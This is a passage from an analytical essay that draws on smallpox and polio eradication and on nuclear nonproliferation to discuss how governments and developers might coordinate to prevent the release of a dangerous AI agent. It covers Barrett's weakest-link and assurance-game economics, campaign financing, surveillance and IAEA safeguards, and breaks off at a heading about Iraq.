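Most of these experiments had undergraduates play for small sums. In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's sessions, a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in two hours. An AI company might gain billions by releasing an agent, and the harm could be far greater. Larger stakes could make people more or less cooperative. Hirshleifer thought that people do their duty in disasters because each can see that everyone's survival depends on it. This requires people to agree that there is a disaster, and AI developers do not agree on that.

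The laboratory games also gave everyone the same payoffs, which the players accepted as facts. No student doubted that the €15 loss was real or thought that missing the target would be good for humanity. The experiments therefore tested mistrust thoroughly but barely tested the unilateralist's curse. They also included no actor who could gain enough from defecting to make it worthwhile whatever the others did. The large groups failed even at the assurance game, the easier of the two release games.

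The experiments made cooperation harder in some ways than it would be in preventing a release, and easier in others. Most of the groups that collapsed could not talk, sign contracts, inspect each other or pay a reluctant member to do more, while companies and governments can do all of these. But a group that chose badly in one round could try again in the next, and a release may allow no second round. The experimenters also fixed the number of players and told everyone what it was, whereas nobody has a complete list of the people who could release a dangerous agent.

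## Smallpox eradication: paying for the countries that could not do it alone

In 1967, smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them. Ten years later it had stopped spreading, and it became the first disease ever eradicated. Eradication means ending a disease everywhere, whereas elimination means stopping it from circulating in one country. The industrialised countries had eliminated smallpox by the 1950s, but travellers kept bringing it back, so those countries had to keep vaccinating their own people.

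*Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) is the history of the campaign written for the World Health Organization (WHO). Its chapter *Lessons and Benefits* estimates that protecting the United States from smallpox cost about $150 million in 1968, including lost working days and delays to shipping. The country no longer had the disease, but Americans received 14.2 million vaccinations that year, and nine people died of complications. The Soviet Union was also free of smallpox. When its delegate proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, he complained that such countries still had to spend large sums on revaccination (*Development of the Global Programme, 1958-1966*).

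The economist Scott Barrett puts this dependence into a formula in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003). Suppose one infected person would infect R0 others in a population with no immunity. The disease dies out in a country if the immune share of the population is at least

pc = 1 − 1/R0

If R0 is 4, for example, three of every four people must be immune. Eradication requires all N countries to reach that share:

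min(p1, p2, ..., pN) ≥ pc

If ninety-nine countries immunise 95 per cent of their people and the hundredth immunises 60 per cent, the disease survives and all hundred must keep vaccinating. Unlike the island's dyke, eradication also has a threshold. Raising the last country from 60 to 70 per cent would save lives there, but the other ninety-nine still could not stop vaccinating.

Countries that had eliminated smallpox could still protect themselves through vaccination, but they had to keep paying for it as long as the disease survived elsewhere. No comparable protection exists against a dangerous AI agent, so a weak link in AI could do far more harm to other countries.

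### From mass vaccination to containment

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, unanimously adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 but provided little money. WHO was then trying to eradicate malaria, an effort that cost more than $2 billion and failed (Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox. The Assembly then approved $2.4 million a year for an intensified programme, by a margin of two votes.

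The programme began in January 1967 and had ten years to finish. Smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and territories, with more than a billion inhabitants. Fenner and colleagues' *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* describes a plan with two parts. Vaccinators would reach at least 80 per cent of the people in every area, a target planners chose because they thought it was achievable. Clinics would report cases so that staff could investigate and contain outbreaks. Field experience suggested that health services were at first recording only about one case in a hundred.

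The second part soon proved more important than the planners had expected. J. M. Lane traces the change to staff of the American Center for Disease Control, who improvised new methods in the field between 1967 and 1969. Smallpox usually spread through prolonged face-to-face contact, so a team could find most of the people a patient might have infected. The team isolated the patient, then vaccinated those contacts and watched them for symptoms. Each round of infection took 10 to 14 days, so a team that acted quickly had time to get ahead of the outbreak.

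By the end of 1968, vaccinators had reached nearly 60 per cent of the population of western and central Africa, and many countries there had added containment teams. The region was free of smallpox by mid-1970. Because it used both methods, its success does not show how much each contributed. East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, is better evidence for containment. Mass vaccination there was far behind schedule in 1969, but Fenner and colleagues report that a brief search and containment programme ended transmission in a population of almost 66 million in 1970.

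Containment also made Barrett's vaccination threshold less demanding in practice. A country that could find and isolate patients quickly needed to vaccinate fewer people, so the weakest countries did not have to contribute as much.

### The last countries, and proof that the disease had gone

India was the largest problem. In December 1966, when it was reporting more than a third of the world's cases, its government ended a five-year vaccination campaign. Reported cases fell from 84,902 in 1967 to 12,773 in 1970, partly because changes to the notification system discouraged reporting. Elsewhere, refugees carried smallpox back into Bangladesh after its war of independence, and Iran and Iraq concealed epidemics.

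By September 1973, smallpox remained endemic only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Tens of thousands of health workers searched for cases in Asia. Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974 and the other three Asian countries in 1975. In Ethiopia, which had few roads and a civil war, teams used helicopters and local volunteers to reach patients. They contained the last Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976, but fighting and refugees had by then spread the disease to Somalia. The last naturally occurring case dates from 26 October 1977.

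Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed smallpox was gone, and some had good reason to distrust their neighbours' reports. WHO therefore sent independent commissions of scientists, including known sceptics, to countries that had gone at least two years without a known case. Each country had to document its searches, and an unconvinced commission could recommend more searches. Indonesia told its visitors they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most countries followed its example. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. A global commission then reviewed the evidence and concluded that smallpox had been eradicated, and the Assembly endorsed that conclusion in May 1980.

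### Barrett's eradication game

Whether countries can manage this by themselves depends on what each gains. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, distinguishes four situations:

| Costs and benefits | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Eradication costs the world more than it is worth | Countries control the disease but do not eradicate it |
| Every country gains by eliminating the disease, whatever the others do | Eradication happens without an agreement |
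| Each country gains by eliminating the disease only if all the others do | An assurance game: all eliminate it, or none does |
| The last country loses by eliminating the disease, though the world gains | A prisoner's dilemma: eradication needs outside enforcement |

The last country with smallpox may have only a weak incentive to eliminate it, because as its neighbours eliminate the disease, fewer infections arrive from abroad and the country gains less from doing the same. It also has no selfish reason to count what other countries would save. For example, elimination might cost it 12 and bring it 8, while the rest of the world would gain 100. WHO could not have forced such a country to act, because it had no power to punish governments that refused.

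Smallpox was easier because India stood to gain far more from eliminating it than it would spend. Barrett estimates that elimination cost India about an extra $17 million and saved it roughly $150 million a year, mostly by avoiding infections. Fenner and colleagues put India's losses from smallpox much higher, at about $722 million in 1967 alone, because they include the future output of people who died. On either estimate, India would recover its costs within two months. It had already tried to eliminate smallpox and failed, which Barrett attributes to a lack of technical and managerial expertise.

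So assurance that other countries would act was not enough. Some countries could not eliminate smallpox alone and needed help, and rich countries had a strong interest in providing it. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that theory gives little reason to expect free riding either in eliminating the disease or in paying for assistance. Yet he writes that the campaign "very nearly failed" because financing was so difficult.

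### What the help consisted of

WHO and the donors built capacity by supplying skills and equipment to governments that could use them, for example to make vaccine. A 1967 survey found that much of the vaccine from developing countries, and some from industrialised ones, did not meet international standards. Some laboratories tested its strength only by vaccinating a group of young children. WHO wrote a production manual, sent consultants to 24 laboratories in 1968 and supplied 30 with equipment and materials. By 1971, laboratories in the endemic regions were making about 250 million doses a year, and all the vaccine in use outside Brazil met the standards.

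In western and central Africa, governments paid their staff and the United States paid for nearly everything else, but not for petrol or vehicle repairs. WHO covered those with small sums. It also wanted its advisers to work in the field alongside national staff, and encouraged those who rarely left the capital to leave the programme. WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox. At times they guided as many as 150,000 workers.

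D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, thought that better management of existing workers mattered more than a large increase in spending. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems: lessons for malaria from the eradication of smallpox* draws on his account. Henderson wrote that, with few exceptions, endemic countries spent little more on eradication than they had been spending on control. This is encouraging for capacity building, but it depended on those countries already having health workers to mobilise.

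### The eradication dividend

Eradication let every country stop vaccinating. Barrett calls the present value of all the vaccination costs avoided in future the eradication "dividend". The United States saved about $150 million a year. To turn an endless annual saving into a single sum, economists divide it by a discount rate, which reflects how much less they value money received later. At 3 per cent, the American saving was worth

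$150 million ÷ 0.03 = $5 billion

International funding for the campaign came to about $100 million. The United States could have paid all of it and still received benefits worth fifty times as much.

Few health programmes abroad offer a donor this kind of return. A rich country that has eliminated measles at home gains little directly when a poor country reduces its measles deaths, because it must still vaccinate its own children. Paying for measles control elsewhere is therefore essentially aid, whereas paying for eradication is an investment that lets the donor stop vaccinating if the last country succeeds. Barrett adds that when eradication is feasible, holding a disease just above zero forever cannot be the best policy, since a small extra effort would end the cost of control.

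The same calculation for the whole world uses annual benefits of about $1.35 billion:

$1.35 billion ÷ 0.03 = $45 billion

Dividing by $100 million gives a benefit-cost ratio of 450 to 1, and Barrett's 2007 paper puts it above 400 to 1. This precision is misleading because about $1 billion of the annual benefit is an estimate of lost output in developing countries, extrapolated mainly from Indian data. The calculation also leaves out roughly $200 million that endemic countries spent, because Barrett counts only spending beyond the cost of control. Henderson's account supports that choice, but including the full $200 million would reduce the ratio to about 150 to 1. Barrett's 2003 paper gave a ratio of 90 to 1, which would still make eradication an excellent bargain.

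### Why the money nearly ran out

Barrett gives a general rule in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Someone will probably supply an all-or-nothing good if the country that benefits most would gain more than the entire cost. Smallpox met this condition easily, but no single country paid the whole bill. From 1967 to 1979, the money came from these sources:

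| Source | Amount (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Endemic countries | about 200 |
| WHO's voluntary fund | 37.6 |
| WHO's regular budget | 33.6 |
| Bilateral aid | 24.3 |
| Other United Nations bodies | 2.5 |

International contributions totalled $98 million, about twice what WHO had forecast. Outside WHO's regular budget, the United States gave about $25 million, Sweden $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million. The Soviet figure probably understates the country's help, which included more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine donated between 1958 and 1979. Donors' accounts valued vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, about half what industrialised countries spent to make it.

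Cash was scarce for much of the campaign. Barrett quotes Henderson's recollection that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. In July 1975, WHO staff estimated that they would need $1.56 million beyond the regular budget for the following year, but they had only $345,000. The missing $1.2 million was about what the United States had spent on smallpox protection every three days in 1968. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson warned in a memorandum that money for the Ethiopian programme would run out in April or May (reproduced in Fenner et al.).

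Barrett offers two explanations. One is the waiting game among donors described earlier, in which the United States may have hoped that others would pay, or thought it fair that they should. The other is that although eradication would benefit millions of taxpayers, none stood to gain enough to lobby for it.

Institutional obstacles made the programme even harder to fund. The failure to eradicate malaria had left donors sceptical, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, decided not to support another eradication attempt. Most of the delegates who voted for the programme came from health ministries, but separate development agencies usually controlled the aid money. Even WHO could not readily move its own funds to the weakest links. At the end of 1970, Henderson calculated that the Americas could use no more than $300,000 of their $569,000 annual smallpox budget, because Brazil was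 close to eliminating the disease. He asked to move the rest to needier regions. The regional director wanted money for malaria in exchange, and WHO's director-general left the allocation unchanged.

Sweden did the most to rescue the campaign in Asia. It gave more than $9 million for India between 1974 and 1976, and joined Norway and Denmark in giving more than $5 million for Bangladesh. The American aid agency later provided $3 million for Ethiopia. Staff had to appeal personally for each contribution, often several times.

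The theory correctly predicted that somebody would find it worthwhile to pay, but not when. More people died because of the delay. Still, a country that failed to eliminate smallpox one year could try again the next, whereas donors who wait too long to help a poorly secured AI developer may not get another chance to prevent a release.

### Reluctant governments and a visible disease

Barrett is broadly right that the holdouts were unable rather than unwilling, but there were exceptions. Ethiopia refused a programme in 1968 and agreed reluctantly the following year. Fenner and colleagues blame slow national action more often on inertia than on lack of resources. WHO could only persuade governments, so its staff sometimes appealed directly to heads of state.

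The severity of smallpox helped the eradication campaign. The disease frightened people and could spread anywhere, but governments tended to give it low priority where a milder form, variola minor, was prevalent, as in Brazil. Elimination also required little of a willing government. In 1967, developing countries spent about ten cents per vaccination, including staff and transport. The vaccine withstood tropical heat, and a single dose gave long-lasting protection. The two-pronged needle that WHO introduced made vaccination easier and used less vaccine.

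Some AI developers may resemble the countries that wanted to eliminate smallpox and did not know how. But no government wanted to keep smallpox circulating for its own benefit, whereas a developer may expect to profit from releasing an agent, and capacity building would not remove that motive.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to check for. Its rash was so distinctive that villagers could identify it, and infected people without a rash did not spread the virus. Nobody carried it for long periods, and survivors were almost always immune for life. Polio is much harder to trace because it usually causes no paralysis.

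The absence of an animal host was just as important, since a virus living in wildlife could have reinfected people after every country had eliminated it. In 1970, doctors in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zaire found patients with monkeypox, which looked like smallpox but came from a different virus. Researchers spent much of the decade establishing that it was not a serious threat to eradication. A dangerous AI agent would be harder for inspectors to find, because a copy can sit unused on a private server without any outward sign.

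## Polio eradication: when the last places hold out

In 1988, eight years after declaring smallpox eradicated, the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The disease mostly affects children under five. According to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)*, the virus usually spreads through faeces, multiplies in the intestine and can invade the nervous system and cause paralysis. Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (2026) gives an estimate of 350,000 cases in 125 countries in 1988. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the Gates Foundation, has since cut cases by more than 99 per cent. Two of the three natural types of the virus are extinct, but type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

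### Cases in 2025 and 2026

Polio now comes from wild poliovirus, which occurs naturally, and from vaccine-derived poliovirus, which descends from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine. The weakened virus can regain its ability to paralyse as it passes from child to child.

The 2025 figures below, and most of those for 2026, come from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026), which runs to 11 August. Later counts for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan come from GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026). Later counts for wild virus come from two reports by the news agency Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) and *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026).

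| Virus | Country | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 count runs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | Afghanistan | 21 | 42 | 23 October |
| Wild | Pakistan | 31 | 12 | 4 December |
| Vaccine-derived | Nigeria | 74 | 39 | 11 August |
| Vaccine-derived | Ethiopia | 40 | 9 | 11 August |
| Vaccine-derived | Chad | 37 | 8 | 11 August |
| Vaccine-derived | Yemen | 31 | 0 | 11 August |
| Vaccine-derived | Angola | 19 | 1 | 11 August |
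| Vaccine-derived | Sudan | 13 | 1 | 11 August |
| Vaccine-derived | DR Congo | 8 | 64 | 7 October |
| Vaccine-derived | South Sudan | 0 | 19 | 7 October |
| Vaccine-derived | All others | 24 | 18 | 11 August |

The 54 wild cases known so far in 2026 exceed the 52 in all of 2025. Afghanistan's count has doubled, while Pakistan's has fallen by more than half. Vaccine-derived virus paralysed nearly five times as many people as wild virus in 2025.

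### Infection without symptoms

Only about one type 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 52 wild cases of 2025 imply roughly 10,000 infections. If 200 people catch the virus, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them becomes paralysed. Even a health service that found every paralysed child would not have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the virus until about 600 people had been infected. A polio team that finds one paralysed child has usually missed about 200 other carriers, so it cannot contain the outbreak as smallpox teams did and has to vaccinate the whole district.

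To find children paralysed by polio, doctors report every child under 15 whose limbs suddenly go limp, whatever the suspected cause, and laboratories test stool samples. WHO counted 53,300 such reports worldwide between January and 11 August 2026. Of these, 18 were wild polio and 112 were vaccine-derived polio. Another 9,399 still awaited a final classification, 2,703 of them for more than 90 days.

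The false alarms help show whether surveillance is working. Other illnesses also cause sudden paralysis, so a working system should find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. A district that reports none probably isn't looking for cases. AI regulators could use the same check, since a large developer that never reports a security incident is more likely to have poor detection than perfect security.

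Sewage sampling can reveal infections that cause no paralysis. Pakistan had 31 cases of wild polio in 2025 but 663 detections of wild virus from other sources, mostly sewage. Germany had three such detections that year and no cases. But a positive sample does not show who is carrying the virus, and the method works poorly in villages without drains.

Both methods can fail during war. In 2016, Nigeria had gone two years without a known wild case when doctors found children paralysed by polio in Borno, a state partly controlled by the armed group Boko Haram. The virus's closest known relative came from a 2011 sample, so the virus had circulated undetected for about five years.

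Samples also have to reach a laboratory. Afghan samples are tested in Islamabad, and WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the border closure on 12 October 2025 left a backlog. In early February 2026, WHO's director-general put the number of wild polio cases in 2025 at 41 (EMPHNET, *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio*, 2026). By March, the total had reached 51, and WHO (2026) was still adding Afghan cases from October and November. The late results made the fall from 99 cases in 2024 smaller than it had first appeared.

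Even an accurate case count can mislead. Pakistan had one wild polio case in 2021 and 74 in 2024. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Independent Monitoring Board, a panel that reviews the eradication campaign, thought the country's apparent progress from 2021 to 2023 was probably a by-product of Covid precautions.

### Unable, unwilling and unreachable

For years India could not stop polio, although its government wanted to and paid for much of the work. In the crowded state of Uttar Pradesh, where sanitation was poor and other gut infections interfered with the vaccine, one dose of the standard oral vaccine protected only about one child in ten against type 1 polio. If each infected child would infect ten others, 90 per cent of children must be immune under Barrett's formula, which would take 22 doses per child. A vaccine against type 1 alone, which India introduced in 2005,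 protected about three in ten per dose, so seven doses would be enough. India kept up its mass campaigns, used the better vaccines and recorded its last wild case in January 2011.

In 2003, political and religious leaders in several northern Nigerian states, including Kano, Kaduna and Zamfara, told parents to refuse the vaccine. They said it contained HIV or substances that would make girls infertile. The rumours were false, but earlier events had made people distrustful. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on children in Kano. Eleven of the 200 children in the trial died, and families said they had never given proper consent. The American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq had deepened suspicion of Western programmes, and a bitter presidential election in 2003 had set much of the Muslim north against the federal government. Parents also wondered why strangers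 kept bringing free polio drops to their doors when local clinics lacked basic medicines.

Kano held out for about eleven months. By 2006, virus from northern Nigeria had reinfected about 20 countries, including Sudan, Yemen and Indonesia, and the response had cost more than $500 million. Nigeria's cases rose from 202 in 2002 to more than 1,100 in 2006.

WHO's assurances did little to end the boycott, because the vaccine's opponents distrusted WHO. Nigerian officials and religious leaders went abroad to watch laboratories test the vaccine, and diplomats sought help from other Muslim countries. Kano agreed to use vaccine made in Indonesia, which has a Muslim majority, and its governor had his own child vaccinated in public. Nigeria took another twelve years to stop the wild virus. The boycott's leaders had nothing to gain from polio and sincerely thought the vaccine was worse than the disease,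 so neither money nor a promise that other states would vaccinate answered their objection. An AI developer that is sure its agent is harmless would be hard to persuade for the same reason. Test results might change its mind, but probably only if they came from people it trusted.

In parts of Pakistan and Afghanistan, many parents would accept the vaccine, but armed groups or governments keep vaccinators away from them. In June 2012, a militant commander banned polio teams from North Waziristan, a Pakistani district on the Afghan border, until American drone strikes stopped. The year before, the CIA had made such bans easier to justify by using a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. Pakistan's cases rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014. That summer an army offensive drove hundreds of thousands of people out of the district, and health workers vaccinated children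 as they left. Cases nationwide fell to eight by 2017.

Insecurity still keeps vaccination teams out of some areas. In July 2026, Pakistan told the monitoring board that it had recorded only three cases that year (State of Children, *Insecurity Hampers Polio Campaign, Watchdog Told*, 2026). By 4 December it had recorded 12. Four were in Bannu, next to North Waziristan, where Xinhua reports that security restrictions have caused children to miss vaccination.

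In 2018, the Taliban stopped house-to-house vaccination campaigns in the parts of Afghanistan they held. After taking over the country, they allowed the campaigns to resume in November 2021, which gave vaccinators access to 3.3 million children they had been unable to reach. The Taliban later ended home vaccination again and moved it to mosques. Zarin TV (2026) reported that experts regard this move as a key factor in the rise in cases, because many children no longer get the vaccine. Afghan health officials instead blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua. Both explanations may be right, because returning families can bring the virus across the border, but it spreads only if enough children are unprotected.

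These holdouts needed different remedies:

| Holdout | Example | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | Uttar Pradesh | Repeated campaigns and a better vaccine |
| Unwilling | Kano | A supplier and messengers whom local leaders trusted |
| Unreachable | North Waziristan | Vaccinating families once they had left |

Training more vaccinators would not have ended the boycott in Kano, and a trusted imam could not have vaccinated children in a district he could not enter. An anonymous AI programmer is similarly unreachable, because nobody knows whom to persuade, pay or threaten.

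### Fatigue and the cost of the last cases

The monitoring board has put the campaign's cost at $22 billion over 37 years, Dawn reported. GPEI's oversight board set the 2026 budget at $786 million and faced questions about the reduction, according to GPEI's *POB Meeting* (2025). The news aggregator Particle News reported in *funding squeeze tests late stage polio fight* that the cut was about 30 per cent and that a shortfall of $1.7 billion was expected through 2029. Donors met in Abu Dhabi in December 2025 to pledge more, but two months later *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) still listed funding gaps among the threats to eradication.

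The 2026 budget comes to about $14.6 million for each of the year's 54 known wild cases, or about $3.7 million per case if vaccine-derived cases are included. This is a poor measure of value, because most of the money goes on preventing other cases, but it shows why donors tire. Spending cannot fall in proportion to cases while carriers go undetected. Pakistan, for example, has found 12 children with wild polio in 2026, and its December campaign aims to vaccinate more than 45 million.

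The effects of the cuts are hard to separate from those of other factors. Wild cases rose in Afghanistan and fell in Pakistan under the same reduced budget. Reports of sudden paralysis were 17 per cent lower in the first part of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, which could mean less paralysis, slower reporting or fewer people looking for it. If fewer people are looking, the cuts will make polio appear rarer than it is.

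Fatigue also makes each donor's contribution more important. GPEI agreed with the monitoring board that a loss of historic donor support would create new challenges, and said it was looking for ways to help countries use limited resources better. Concentrating on the areas at highest risk is the obvious way to save money, but it makes an imported virus harder to detect elsewhere. Wild virus reached Malawi in 2021 and Mozambique in 2022, and paralysed nine people across the two countries.

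### A vaccine that can start outbreaks

Poor countries rely on the oral vaccine because it is cheap, needs no needle and produces strong immunity in the gut, where the virus multiplies. Vaccinated children shed the weakened virus for a few weeks and can immunise others by passing it on. The weakened virus soon dies out if most people around them are immune, but where many are not, it can spread for a year or more and mutate until it paralyses people as wild virus does. By late November 2019, vaccine-derived virus had caused 157 cases that year and wild virus 107, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *More children sickened by polio vaccine than by wild virus* (2019).

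The injected vaccine contains killed virus and cannot cause outbreaks. It protects the recipient well against paralysis but does less to stop the virus from growing in the gut and spreading. GPEI therefore plans to eradicate wild polio with the oral vaccine and then end that vaccine's use everywhere, according to its *Annual Report*.

Barrett analyses that last step in *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* (2010). Suppose the wild virus is gone, and a country loses 3 a year by continuing with the oral vaccine, including the harm from the cases it causes. The country loses nothing by stopping if its neighbours stop too. If one of them continues, its vaccine virus can cross the border and infect children born since the country stopped, with an expected loss of 8. Each country then wants to stop only if the others will, so this is another assurance game. A country that can afford the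 injected vaccine depends less on its neighbours. The United States switched to it entirely in 2000, long before anyone could promise that the rest of the world would stop using the oral vaccine.

Countries tried a partial version of this in April 2016. Wild type 2 poliovirus had disappeared, so 155 countries and territories withdrew the type 2 component of the oral vaccine within about two weeks. They coordinated almost perfectly, but type 2 outbreaks multiplied. Vaccine-derived virus was already circulating in places with low immunity, and children born after the switch had little protection in the gut. Health workers had to fight the outbreaks with more live type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new ones. WHO counted 448 type 2 cases in 2024 and 228 in 2025. A newer type 2 vaccine, in emergency use since 2021, is much less likely to revert to a harmful form, but it can still do so where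 few children are immune.

To withdraw the oral vaccine safely, countries must act simultaneously, after outbreaks have ended and while immunity is high, and monitors must be able to find any virus that remains. A few people with immune disorders can also shed vaccine virus for years without symptoms. Countries will need injected vaccine and emergency stocks long after the last wild case, so eradicating polio will save less than eradicating smallpox did.

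### Control or eradication

Some of the strongest doubts have come from veterans of the smallpox campaign, including Isao Arita, who led it in its final years. *Is Polio Eradication Realistic?* (2006), which he wrote with Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner, proposed that the world settle for effective control. Routine immunisation would keep polio rare, freeing health workers and money for diseases that kill far more children. Missed targets have since strengthened their case. The Independent Monitoring Board's *24th IMB Report* (2025) recorded that the programme had missed its goals of stopping both wild and vaccine-derived virus by the end of 2023. The programme will almost certainly miss its later target of interrupting wild transmission in 2026.

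Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied to the early critics in *Eradication versus Control for Poliomyelitis* (2007). In their model, holding polio at a low level for twenty years cost more than eradicating it, and cheaper forms of control allowed many more cases. They also warned against wavering, in which governments cut vaccination because cases are low and then have to spend more when outbreaks follow. WHO has estimated that abandoning the effort could lead to 200,000 cases a year within a decade. The 2026 budget would come to about $3,900 per case prevented if it prevented 200,000 cases, and about $39,000 if it prevented 20,000.

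Supporters of control would still work to limit polio, so the 200,000 figure overstates what they would accept. The better argument for eradication is that control has no end date and needs good routine immunisation in the places that have failed to provide it. Defenders of eradication can also point to India and Nigeria, which both succeeded after looking hopeless. Barrett's argument against holding a disease just above zero also favours eradication, but only if the last step is feasible, which now depends heavily on whether the Taliban let vaccinators back into people's homes.

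People can debate whether to settle for controlling polio instead of eradicating it, because the world can tolerate a few hundred cases a year and keep vaccinating. If one released AI agent were enough to harm everyone, even a low level of release would be intolerable.

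## Nuclear nonproliferation: inspections, bargains and control of materials

Several governments have wanted nuclear weapons, whereas none wanted smallpox. Barrett (2010), in *Why Cooperate?*, counts nuclear nonproliferation as a global public good. He classes disease eradication as a weakest-link good and nonproliferation as mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they will not do. However, he treats one part of the nuclear problem, securing nuclear materials, as a weakest-link good.

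The two categories need different remedies. A country that tries to eliminate a disease and fails lacks something others can give it, such as a good vaccine. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, observes that weakest-link goods therefore give each nation a reason to support the development and stability of all the others. Mutual restraint provides no such reason, because a country needs no help to refrain from building a bomb, and help may give it the means to build one. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on a promise of peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

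A problem can be both a weakest-link problem and a mutual-restraint problem, because the first term describes how contributions combine and the second describes why an actor might refuse to contribute. Holding back dangerous AI agents may be an example, since some developers would gain by releasing them.

### Fear, ambition and what changes them

Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes the spread of nuclear weapons as the result of many prisoner's dilemmas between pairs of local rivals. Suppose two neighbours would both be better off if neither had the bomb, but either could bully the other if it alone had one. One neighbour's payoffs might be:

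| | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 0 | −6 |
| Arm | 4 | −3 |

Arming is better whatever the rival does, so both arm and get −3.

Suppose a powerful ally promises to defend the state as long as it stays unarmed, which reduces the state's loss if only its rival arms from 6 to 2. Staying unarmed is then the better choice if the rival arms, but arming still brings a gain of 4 if the rival doesn't, so the guarantee removes only the defensive reason to arm. A penalty of 5 on arming would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, even without an ally. The penalty may need to be much larger if the state fears for its survival. A state that expects an armed rival to destroy it might put the loss from being unarmed at 20, and then only a penalty above 17 would stop it from arming in reply.

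In the mid-1970s, the United States combined a guarantee with a threat to stop South Korea's secret weapons programme. It kept troops in the country and warned that it would reconsider the whole relationship if the programme continued. South Korea gave up the programme. Verdier argues that the superpowers could tailor such mixtures of threats and bribes to each state. States that lose little by staying unarmed join on the general terms of a treaty, those that lose more also get private inducements, and those that would lose the most face exclusion and punishment.

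No court or police force can make governments keep such bargains. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that agreements between countries must be self-enforcing, which means it must be in members' own interest to keep them and to carry out any threats against those who do not.

### The bargain of 1968

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or agreed inspections. France, which had made no such commitment, held its first test in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) covers this moratorium and the American and Soviet talks that produced a more durable agreement. Although the two governments were rivals in almost everything else, neither wanted more countries to acquire nuclear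 weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise to pursue disarmament and not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology.

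The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) puts the treaty's membership at 191 states, including North Korea, even though it announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The nuclear states have only partly kept their side of the bargain. Russia and the United States scrapped most of their Cold War warheads, but New START, their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, has expired. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and that nobody can force any nuclear state to disarm.

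### Counting uranium and plutonium

Safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, work much like a bank audit. The operator of each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors test those accounts against what is there. For any period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and closes with 207 kg, 3 kg is missing. Someone may have stolen it, or the scales may be slightly off. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains an explosive chain reaction.

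Accounting works well at small plants but badly at very large ones. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and seal containers, so that they do not have to remeasure everything at each visit.

They also check items at random. If a store holds N sealed cans and d of them are empty, the number n that an inspector must open to keep the chance of missing the fraud down to β is approximately

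n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

If ten of 1,000 cans are empty, an inspector must open about 259 to have only a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten. If one can's worth of material is enough for a bomb and only one can is empty, the inspector must open 950 for the same 5 per cent chance of missing it.

Inspections must be timely as well as accurate. A state with highly enriched uranium metal could turn it into bomb components in a week or two, so an annual check would come too late. The IAEA aims to check such material about once a month, and ordinary reactor fuel, which needs much more processing, about once a year. Even perfect inspections can only alert other governments, which must then respond in the time that remains.

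### What inspectors missed in Iraq

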